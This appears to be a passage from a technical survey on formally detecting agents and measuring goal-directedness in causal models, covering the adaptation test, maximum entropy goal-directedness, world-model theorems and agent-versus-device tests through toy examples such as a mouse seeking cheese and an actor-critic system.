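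Suppose the message is a variable that the model observes, so the model's policy is a rule for turning messages into advice. To check whether the policy responds directly to the heater's mechanism, Algorithm 1 changes that mechanism and holds everything else fixed, including the message. The model still reads "the heater warms the room" and gives the same advice, so the algorithm draws no arrow from the heater's mechanism to the policy and finds no agent.

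Alternatively, the modeller can treat the message as part of how the experimenter makes the change, and leave it out of the graph. The conversation then takes the place of the training, and the policy is the rule that the model follows for the rest of the conversation. This rule does change with the heater. Kenton and colleagues treated the bandit the same way when they dropped the first round but kept its effect on the second.

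The second treatment seems fairer. The agent is supposed to find out about interventions on mechanisms somehow, and a human who heard about the heater from a colleague would still count as an agent. But this treatment also lets some very simple devices pass. A thermostat with a switch marked "heater reversed" would respond correctly to this one change but to no other.

A language model could also fail the second check for a terminal edge, which requires the response to disappear when the choice has no effects. Suppose a user says that the thermostat is disconnected, so its setting makes no difference, and then asks which setting to use with a heater that cools the room. If the model's answer still depends on what the heater does, the arrow remains and the procedure doesn't label the answer a decision. To pass, the model must respond sensibly both to news about the world and to news that its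 own choice no longer matters.

Researchers do apply tests of this kind to trained models on their own. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an agent's intentions by how it would adapt, and use a behavioural version of this definition to infer the intentions of language models. In their example, Alice waters her plants but would no longer want to if they were guaranteed to grow anyway, which shows that she waters them to make them grow.

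### What a system needs in order to adapt without retraining

The switch on the thermostat covers one change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a system must have learned if it can cope with a very wide range of changes. After a change, their agent receives a description of it as an extra input, and its policy has to do well without retraining. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to find out what works.

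They prove that if a system responds optimally to every such change, we can use its policies to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility. The proof finds the point at which the system switches from one choice to another. Suppose an onlooker bets on which side of the mouse's box holds the cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but we don't know this. We tell the onlooker that with probability r we will move the cheese to the left, and otherwise leave it where it is. The chance that it's on the right is now 0.9 × (1 − r), which falls to one half when r is 4/9. An optimal onlooker therefore switches its bet from right to left at r = 4/9, and we can calculate the original 0.9 from that value of r.

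The theorem has several conditions:

- The changes must include all "local" interventions, meaning those that alter a variable's value without reference to other variables, as well as random mixtures of them.
- At least some differences in the environment must change which policy is best.
- The agent's decision must not affect the rest of the environment on the way to its utility. The onlooker's bet meets this condition, but the mouse's choice doesn't, because it changes the mouse's position.
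- The result holds for almost all environments, which leaves out finely tuned ones where some variable makes no difference to expected utility.

If the system falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate and can miss weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a change. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the main result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as the mouse.

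Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem about new goals in an unchanging environment. Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. It must manage sequences of up to n sub-goals, succeeding at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider can recover it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

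√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the mouse can run back to the middle and try again repeatedly, and its chance of ending up on the side it chose is 0.75. If it performs optimally on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, we can estimate this chance from its policy to within about 0.06. If it succeeds only half as often as an optimal mouse, the error is still at most 0.09. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, such as "slip at most r times in n tries" and "slip more than r times", and the estimate comes from the value of r at which it switches.

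Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needn't encode any of this if it pursues only goals it must reach in its next step. In their experiments, agents failed completely at some long goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the agents' policies still yielded a fairly accurate model of an environment with 20 states and five actions. Later proofs make weaker assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random policies and hidden states, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the tasks.

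The theorem about new goals is less relevant to the adaptation test than the one about new environments. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know which once somebody interferes with one of them. A frozen policy whose only input about the task is its goal could also fail the second check, because it might still go left when given one goal and right when given another after somebody disconnected its actions from their effects.

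A policy that meets Richens and Everitt's conditions can respond without retraining when somebody changes the effects of its actions, because its response depends only on the frozen policy and the description of the change. If the response also disappears when its actions have no effects, the policy passes the test without its training process, for the same reason that Everitt gives for calling humans proper agents. The theorems establish what such a policy must encode, but not that any existing language model has such a policy. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof doesn't show that a system uses the encoded information, for instance to plan.

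Richens and Everitt note that their result also covers a system that works out for itself what has changed. Such a system doesn't need a person to describe the change, who might otherwise seem to belong inside the boundary in place of the trainer. For example, a language model that can switch on the heater and read a thermometer might notice the room getting colder and reverse its own rule without help from its designers.

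## How does maximum entropy goal-directedness score a system?

MEG scores how well a supposed goal predicts what a system already does, so MacDermott and colleagues first have to work out what behavior a goal predicts. A perfectly competent mouse that wanted cheese would always get it, but a mouse that gets it four times in five still seems to want it.

In the running example, a mouse starts in the middle, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability, and it can tell which. S is the side the cheese is on, D is the mouse's move, and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese, which it does whenever it moves toward the cheese. The mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. The supposed goal is a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

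### From a goal to a score

The calculation starts with the range of expected utilities that policies can attain. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese averages −1, one that always moves toward it averages +1, and mixtures of the two policies give every value in between. The mouse being scored averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Many policies average a utility of 0.6. For example, a mouse could always get the cheese when it is on the left and get it 60% of the time when it is on the right. But wanting cheese gives no reason to do better on the left, so a prediction based only on the goal shouldn't include that difference. MacDermott's group therefore picks the most random policy for each attainable utility. They measure randomness by entropy, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability of each choice, in units called nats. The lopsided policy has an entropy of 0.34 nats.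 A policy of going for the cheese 80% of the time on both sides has 0.50 nats, the maximum for any policy that averages 0.6.

For a single decision, each of these most random policies chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better option more often. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids the cheese. The probability of moving toward the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

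The next step is to find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse. A policy's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse did. The best predictor here has β = log 2, and its accuracy is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between two options has an accuracy of log ½ = −0.69. Subtracting this from the best predictor's accuracy gives a score of 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69.

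In general, the maximum entropy goal-directedness of a policy π with respect to a utility U is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | parents of D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ],

where the maximum is over the most random policies π*, the sum is over the decisions, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at D.

One can read the score as the average evidence that the behaviour gives for the goal over random choice. Ten choices by the 80% mouse give 1.9 nats of evidence on average, equivalent to the goal explaining the choices about seven times as well as coin-tossing. Ten choices by a mouse that never misses would favour the goal by a factor of 1,024.

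A predictable system can still score zero. A mouse that always goes right gets the cheese half the time, and no value of β predicts its moves better than a coin toss, so its score for cheese is zero. The lopsided mouse scores 0.19, the same as the even one, because the goal explains how often it succeeds but not why it does better on the left.

A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's success rate is to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it. They note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random.

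### When nobody knows the goal

An analyst may suspect that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by defining the score for a class of utility functions as the highest score of any function in the class.

The most general version from MacDermott and colleagues needs only a set of target variables, which are the variables the supposed goal is about. The class of utility functions then includes every function of those variables. In the mouse's case, T has two values, so a utility function can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent. Preferring cheese and preferring no cheese give the same score, and indifference gives zero. MacDermott and colleagues treat the utility as a hypothesis about the system and add it to the model as an extra node downstream of the targets.

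The targets must include something the decisions affect, but they can also include things the decisions don't. Adding S, the side the cheese is on, lets the class include a mouse that cares much more about cheese on the left than on the right. The lopsided mouse's score then rises from 0.19 to about 0.36. Similarly, a system that takes instructions pursues different outcomes on different occasions, so it can look aimless unless the targets include the instruction.

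### What the theorems guarantee

Economists usually treat a utility function as the same if you double every value or add a constant. Neither change affects the MEG score. Doubling the utilities halves the best value of β, so the set of predictions stays the same.

MEG adapts an older method, Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't have this property when someone plugs in their own utility. With the mouse's utility and β fixed at 1, the accuracy for the 80% mouse is −0.53. Doubling the utility lowers it to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing. The older method also finds only linear utility functions, which are weighted sums of given features chosen to explain observed behaviour, whereas MEG can use any utility function.

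The score is never negative, because random choice is always among the predictions. Its maximum is the sum of log |dom(D)| over the decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. If two of four options are equally good, a system that always takes one of them scores at most log 2 out of a possible log 4, since it could have picked a good option by luck. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a high score may partly reflect a long task.

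A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect. If its actions don't influence the targets, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random of them chooses uniformly. The set of predictions then contains only the random baseline, and subtracting the baseline from itself leaves zero.

Theorem 4.1 shows that a system scores at least as high for the means to an end as for the end itself. Here the end is a target T, and the means are a set of variables S that screens off the decisions from T, meaning that once we know S, the decisions carry no further information about T. The proof converts each utility function over T into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so every prediction based on T is also a prediction based on S.

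MacDermott and colleagues call such variables pseudo-terminal goals, because the system appears to pursue them for their own sake. The theorem implies that if the state of the world tomorrow screens off today's decisions from next week, a system directed at something next week must also appear directed at something tomorrow, so an analyst needn't wait a week for the evidence.

The 80% mouse shows why the screening condition matters. It ends up on the left and on the right equally often, so it scores zero for its final position, although it scores 0.19 for cheese. Position alone doesn't screen off the mouse's move from the cheese, because the move also carries information about which side the cheese was on. Position and the cheese's side together do screen it off, so the score for that pair is at least 0.19.

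In the icy box from the earlier example, the mouse can't see the cheese, and position does screen off the choice from the cheese. The scores for position and cheese are then equal because, whichever of the two the mouse wants, some value of β matches any probability of going right. The adaptation test could show that this mouse wanted cheese and not a particular square, but MEG can't.

### Computing the score over many steps

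When a system makes a series of decisions, a good choice now depends on what it will do later. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which the system sees the current state at every step and the next state depends only on that state and the chosen action. They prove that each attainable utility in such a process has exactly one most random policy, which again has a single rationality parameter.

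Soft value iteration finds this policy by working backwards. At the last step, the value Q of an action is its expected utility. At each earlier step,

Q(action) = E[ utility now + (1/β) log Σ exp(β × Q(next action)) ],

where the sum is over the actions available at the next step. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(β × Q). Ordinary value iteration would use the value of the best next action in place of the logarithm. The logarithm gives credit for keeping options open as well as for utility. If the next step were the 80% mouse's choice, it would contribute 1.32, made up of 0.6 in expected utility and 0.72 for the randomness of the choice.

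Algorithm 1 applies when the utility is known. It starts with a value of β, runs soft value iteration and compares the expected utility of the real policy with that of the predicted one. It raises β if the real policy does better and lowers β if the real policy does worse. For the mouse, starting from zero and adding the whole difference each time gives β = 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.68, approaching log 2. The accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a lower one. For a perfect policy, β would have to be infinite, but the score still converges.

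Algorithm 2 also searches for the utility function, which it represents with an adjustable function such as a neural network. In each round, it updates β as before and adjusts the utility function, roughly by raising the utility of states that the real system visits more often than predicted. The search can stop at a utility function that is better than similar ones but not the best, so the true score for the class is at least as high as the algorithm's answer.

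### A windy cliff

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square up with probability 0.3. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1. For the unknown-utility scores, they used a small neural network to assign a utility to each state. This is early evidence from a single toy environment.

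In one experiment, they degraded the best policy by making it act at random with probability ε:

| ε | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behaviour becomes random, as they should. But the known-utility score is already tiny at ε = 0.1, when the system still follows the best policy nine times in ten. This is probably because the system steps off the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour, whereas a policy with a high β makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. A β low enough to account for the falls predicts far too many detours. So the score depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

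In the other experiment, the system always followed a best policy, but the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal over more squares:

| Length of goal region (squares) | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-utility score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score does fall until the goal region is three squares long, but it rises slightly at four. The unknown-utility score hardly changes. Even with a long goal region, the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts that policy better than the real reward does.

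The first row shows that Algorithm 2 can miss the best utility function. The unknown-utility score is the highest score of any utility function the network can represent. A network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent the real reward on 40 squares, at least very nearly, and the real reward scores 37.8. The true unknown-utility score should therefore be about 37.8 or more, but the algorithm's runs averaged 34.3. In a larger environment, where nobody knows the real reward, researchers would have no such score to compare against, so they could not detect such a miss.

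### What the score needs and what it leaves out

An analyst can estimate how a system behaves from recordings of it, but soft value iteration also requires information about what would happen under other policies. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that observation alone is not enough to compute MEG. They also expect the computation to become intractable in large environments.

Later papers have tended to use the idea behind MEG without the calculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), on human override of AI systems, cites MEG to show that goals can be attributed explicitly, relative to stated candidates. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses MEG but compares a model's moves in a grid with the best possible moves. In one grid, the model sometimes picked up a key that opened nothing, and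 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward that key. A MEG score for reaching the goal square would count those moves as errors, and would reveal their pattern only if the key were added to the targets.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a limitation, which is that the score depends on the choice of targets. A highly goal-directed system can score low if nobody thinks to include its target, and splitting a variable into finer values can also change the score. Any deterministic policy can get the maximum score when the targets are its own actions, so they conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little.

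MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that the score covers only the situations the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they spend the rest of the run in different places as a result. The rock that happens to block a pipe shows the same limit. Suppose a modeller treats the rock's size as a decision with three options, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock always has that size, so it scores log 3, or 1.10 nats, which is the maximum. The adaptation test doesn't count this rock as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG after interventions might separate true goals from accidental ones, but leave this for future work. They also hope to define utilities over a neural network's internal states, so that the measure takes in more than the network's behaviour.

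### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and some of their objections are counterexamples to MEG. If the box contains no cheese, every strategy is optimal, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

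A system can't affect whether it gets cheese that isn't there, so its score is zero and this objection fails. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in that box, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true only in the sense that none of them is evidence of wanting cheese, because MEG measures the amount of evidence and doesn't rank a policy against the best available score. Jørgensen and colleagues need an extra condition to exclude agents with a constant utility, whereas MEG gives those agents a score of zero without one.

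MEG does, however, fail to separate having a goal from being able to reach it, which Rajcic and Søgaard want a measure to do. A mouse that sniffs every corner of an empty box is probably looking for cheese, yet it also scores zero. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, although Everitt also worked on MEG. They propose dividing a system's improvement over random choice by the improvement it would achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 1 on this measure if its poor nose keeps it from doing better, and 0.6 if it could find the cheese every time. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases.

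Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this alternative might resolve their counterexamples. But its score is undefined for the empty box, because no policy there beats random choice and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

Their second counterexample replaces the mouse with a stone. They concede that the zero-influence result may already deal with it, and it does if the model gives the stone no options or only options that make no difference. But suppose the model gives the stone the mouse's options: move toward the cheese, move away or stay put. The stone always stays put. The best prediction comes from supposing that it avoids the cheese, which rules out the first option and splits the probability evenly between the other two. Staying put then has a probability of one half instead of one third, so the stone scores log 1.5, or 0.41 nats. The zero-influence result doesn't apply here,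 because the options in the model affect the outcome even though the stone can never take them. The counterexample is therefore still an objection to careless modelling, and an analyst has to know which options a system really has before scoring it.

In the third counterexample, the cheese is a black hole, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think whether MEG handles this depends on what it means to affect a utility. The theorem does depend on whether the modeller draws an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate, but the score doesn't. If every policy leads to the same expected utility, the only prediction is random choice, and the score is zero. It would be positive only if the targets included something the mouse can control, such as which side it falls in from.

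Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. The zero-influence result doesn't help, because the mouse affects all of these outcomes. If they always occur together in the box, they get the same score.

Theorem 4.1 makes the difficulty worse, because it implies that a goal never scores lower than another goal that it screens off from the mouse's move. A detailed description of an outcome therefore never scores lower than a vaguer one, and eating the cheese never scores lower than ending hunger if the mouse affects its hunger only by eating. An analyst who looked for the highest score would tend to choose the most detailed and most immediate goals. Experiments could answer some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions, for example by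 swapping the cheese for a different piece or testing whether a well-fed mouse still goes for it. But those experiments change the mouse's world, and MEG as MacDermott and colleagues define it scores the mouse's behaviour only in the world as it is.

### Agent or device?

One way to avoid such over-detailed goals is to penalise complicated ones. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already based a test of agency on this kind of comparison. It also starts from Dennett, but it compares describing a system as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with describing it as an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The test gives each kind of description a prior probability of one half and uses Bayes' rule to work out which one the behaviour supports.

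In the general version, every computable rule counts as a device, and a rule's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. An agent description is better when the goal is short and the rule is long. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which is a huge list of weights but is easy to describe as wanting to win at Go. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat borderline, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

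A technical problem with this version is that one can describe any agent as a device by writing a program that works out the best action for a goal and then adding the goal. The program has a fixed length, so the device description is longer than the agent description by at most that length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute, which would heavily penalise device descriptions of this kind.

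They tested a simpler version in a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible agents each wanted one of the balloons, and the possible devices chose each move based on their last move and what was in front of them. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path, in nats, so a lower figure means a better explanation:

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
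| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The test classifies the second and third paths as agents and the others as devices, although the result for the random path is close, with a 0.92 probability of a device. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Describing that path took 92.14 nats for an agent with a fixed goal, 30.30 for an agent whose goal could change, and 64.49 for a device.

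The main difference from MEG is which alternatives the goal is compared with. Choosing at random among four directions for 25 steps has a log loss of 34.66 nats, so wanting a balloon explains the circles worse than random choice does, and both methods would reject that goal. The methods give different results for the thermostat. If its decisions are the only ones that keep the room at the right temperature, MEG gives it the maximum score of log 2 for each on-or-off decision, because MEG compares the goal only with random choice. Orseau and colleagues also compare the thermostat's goal with a simple rule, and the goal does poorly in that comparison.

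Orseau and colleagues describe their result as a subjective probability because the rule that a goal has to beat depends on the observer's prior knowledge and computing power. MEG doesn't need a prior over rules, but it depends on the chosen variables. Orseau and colleagues also assume that the system is clearly identified and its inputs and outputs are known, so their method can't help an analyst decide where the system ends.

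## How many agents does the adaptation test find when one contains others?

In the adaptation test, Algorithm 2 sorts decisions and utilities into groups joined by terminal edges, and each group is one agent. Two groups can't share a variable, because it would join them into one. So within a single graph, agents never overlap and no agent contains another.

In the price-setting firm, suppose finance makes its forecast only for the accuracy bonus and sales sets the price only for the revenue bonus. A terminal edge runs from each bonus to the policy of the department that pursues it, and no terminal edge starts at profit. The test finds two agents, finance and sales, and labels profit a chance variable. If both departments cared only about profit, the test would find only one agent, the firm. It can't find all three at once, so an analyst who wants to see both the firm and its departments has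 to model the company twice, with different variables, and run the test on each model.

### One learning system, two graphs

Kenton and colleagues analyze an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. In their one-step version, the action A affects the state S, which affects the reward R. The critic's output Q lists its estimate for each action. The actor's utility Y is the estimate for the action it takes. The critic's utility W is −(R − Y)², so the critic does best when that estimate matches the reward.

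Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.7, and action 0 does so with probability 0.2. The reward is 1 with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad state, and otherwise 0. The expected rewards are:

- action 0: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- action 1: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

An accurate critic reports these two numbers, and the actor takes action 1.

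Now an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions on the state. Algorithm 1 tests whether the actor's policy responds directly by holding every other mechanism fixed, including the critic's. The critic's estimate for action 1 therefore stays at 0.66, and the actor keeps taking that action although it now brings only 0.26, so the graph has no arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's policy. When the experimenter instead holds the actor fixed and lets the critic learn, the critic lowers its estimate for action 1 to 0.26, so the graph does have an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy. That arrow isn't terminal, because the critic would ignore the state if the state had no effect on the reward.

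The terminal edges run from Y's mechanism to the actor's policy and from W's mechanism to the critic's policy. The test finds two agents, an actor whose utility is higher when the estimate is high and a critic whose utility is higher when the estimate is accurate. Neither has the reward as its utility.

The coarser graph contains only A, S and R, so the experimenter no longer holds the critic fixed. After the swap, the critic learns the new values, the actor follows them, and the action changes from 1 to 0. The action's policy now responds to the state's mechanism and, through a terminal edge, to the reward's. The test finds one agent, which chooses A to get R. Kenton's group offered this graph as an accurate description without arguing for it, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that it is a valid simplification of the detailed one.

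The proof assumes that the critic is right about both actions. W alone doesn't ensure this, because it penalises errors only about the action the actor takes. Suppose the critic wrongly reported 0.1 for action 1. The actor would then always take action 0, the critic's estimate of 0.26 for that action would be correct, and neither the actor nor the critic would gain by changing. There would still be an actor and a critic, but together they wouldn't maximise reward.

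### What a wrong diagram hides

The number of agents matters to a safety analyst partly because it affects which incentives the analysis finds. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if influencing that variable is a way for it to gain utility. To check for one, imagine that the variable X comes out as if the agent had made some other choice d, while everything else responds to the choice it really made. The incentive exists if, for every best policy, some d makes the expected utility different:

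E[U with X set as under d] ≠ E[U].

The mouse on the ice gets the cheese with probability 0.70 when it goes right. If it still chose right but its position were what it would have been had it gone left, the probability would be 0.30, so the mouse has an instrumental control incentive on its position. A variable that the agent affects only as a side effect doesn't qualify. Everitt's group proved that a graph allows such an incentive on X exactly when it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility.

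In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether analysts could trust this kind of diagram. His example, which Kenton and colleagues report from a private communication, was a reasonable-looking diagram of the actor-critic system that doesn't treat the actor as an agent. The only decision is the critic's output Q, and the only utility is W. The path from Q to W doesn't pass through the state or the reward, so the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence either one. But it clearly is, since training steers the system towards whichever action produces the rewarding state. The diagram doesn't show this because the critic affects the actor's choice through the actor's policy, and the diagram has no arrows between policies.

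The same diagram would also mislead someone looking for intentions. Ward and colleagues distinguish intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from instrumental control incentives, which concern what optimal policies would gain from control. But they prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Christiano's diagram has no such path through the state, so it would seem to rule out the agent intentionally influencing the state.

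The adaptation test corrects the labels, but the corrected graph still doesn't show the incentive. Everitt's criterion applies to graphs with a single decision, and applying it to each agent separately fails because the actor's decision affects the actor's own utility directly, not through the state. The path from that decision through the state and the reward ends at W, the critic's utility.

| Graph | Decisions | Utilities | Incentive to control state and reward |
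|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's | Q | W | none |
| Detailed | A and Q | Y and W | none for either agent alone |
| Coarse | A | R | yes |

In the coarse graph, the path A → S → R shows the incentive. With the numbers above, expected reward would fall from 0.66 to 0.26 if the state were what it would have been under action 0. Kenton et al. suggest that a future multi-agent version of the concept should capture the joint influence of actor and critic. Until someone develops one, an analyst could label the detailed graph correctly and still miss the incentive of the whole system.

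### Dropping a variable

The thermometer example from the discussion of training shows that the variables that make up an agent can change even when the number of agents doesn't. When the graph left out the blueprint, the thermometer was the decision. Kenton and colleagues also draw a graph that keeps the blueprint but leaves out whether the readings are correct. There the thermometer is the utility, as if the designer simply wanted that kind of thermometer. The test finds one agent in each graph.

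The actor-critic result changes for the same reason. Algorithm 1 holds fixed the mechanisms of variables in the graph, but anything outside the graph can still adapt, and its adaptation appears to belong to a variable it influences. The designer's adaptation therefore shows up in the thermometer and the critic's in the action.

The actor-critic system supports Kenton's view that coarse-graining can change the number of agents. Kenton's other expectation, that coarse-graining doesn't change whether there are any agents, fails for some simplifications. If a modeller drops both the position and the cheese from the mouse's graph, the mouse's policy has nothing to respond to, and the test finds no agent. The paper warns that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the test discovers agents.

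### Should a fitted model count as an agent?

The test doesn't classify the recommender's predicted clicks as a decision, even when engineers fit the click predictor to past data. The critic also learns to predict a number that something else maximises, but it counts as an agent. The main difference is that the actor-critic graph includes the critic's error, while the recommender's graph omits the click predictor's error.

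A modeller could add the predictor's forecast for a past post, P, and its error on that post, L, to the model. Suppose three users clicked 0, 0 and 6 times, and the predictor has to give one number for all of them. The forecast is the mean, 2, if training minimises squared error, and the median, 0, if it minimises absolute error. So the forecast's mechanism responds to the rule for measuring error. If the error no longer depended on the forecast, training would have nothing to improve and the response would disappear. The arrow from L's mechanism to P's mechanism therefore passes both checks for a terminal edge, and the predictor together with its training counts as an agent whose goal is accuracy.

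By this standard, a process that fits a single number to three data points is an agent. A spreadsheet cell that computes the mean also gives 2, but it isn't an agent, because it would still give 2 if somebody measured the error differently. This makes "agent" a weak label, since nobody would worry about a fitted average as they might about a recommender.

The risk of manipulation depends more on what the predictor responds to. Everitt and colleagues specified that it must predict whether the original user would click, leaving out any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggested training it on how many clicks each post would get if users saw it individually. A predictor trained this way would still be an agent once its error was in the graph. But it wouldn't respond to how a series of posts shifts opinions, so the recommender couldn't learn to exploit those shifts through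 it.

### Two agents with a shared goal

Theorem 1, which guarantees that the test recovers the right agents, assumes that each agent's decisions and utilities form their own connected group. Kenton and colleagues give an assistance game as an example that breaks this assumption. A human and a robot each act twice, and both want to satisfy the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does, such as pointing at the kettle to ask for tea.

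All four policies respond to the shared utility for its own sake, so terminal edges join them and the test finds one agent. Kenton's group believe that the mechanised graph is correct and that the error arises when Algorithm 2 groups the decisions.

Treating partners as one agent can produce wrong predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Their shared utility is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 twice, but two separate agents can get stuck both choosing 0. Each is then playing a best response, because switching alone would reduce the utility from 1 to 0.

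The two agents can merge even if they share only some of their goals. Suppose the firm gives each department a single company share. Each still cares almost entirely about its bonus, but the theorem allows the experimenter to impose any rule, including one under which the bonuses don't depend on what the departments do. The departments can then influence only the value of their shares, so both policies respond to profit. The terminal edges to each department's bonus remain, and everything joins into one agent. The test gives this result however small the common interest is. Two rival shopkeepers would also merge if both could help prevent a flood in their street and the modeller included the flood.

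### One shopkeeper, two agents

The test can also divide one person into several agents. Suppose a shopkeeper sets the prices of bread and milk, and each price affects only the profit on that product. The terminal edges form two separate groups, so the test finds a bread agent and a milk agent.

Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result as a consequence of their simplifying assumption that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently. Their reason for the assumption is that if somebody can make two decisions entirely independently, no experiment can show whether one agent made both.

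An experiment could distinguish one agent from two if the decisions affected each other's results. Suppose cutting the price of bread reduces the profit on bread by £5 but brings in customers who add £8 to the profit on milk. A shopkeeper who gets both profits will cut the price, whereas someone who gets only the bread profit won't. The bread price would then respond to the milk profit only in the first case, so the test would correctly find one agent in that case and two in the other.

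The modeller could also reduce the two agents to one without any such interaction, by adding the shop's bank balance to the graph. The shopkeeper cares about both profits only because they feed into the balance, so the balance becomes the single utility. Adding variables can also increase the number of agents. For example, adding the critic, along with its estimates and error, to the coarse actor-critic graph raises the count from one to two.

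### A teacher who disappears

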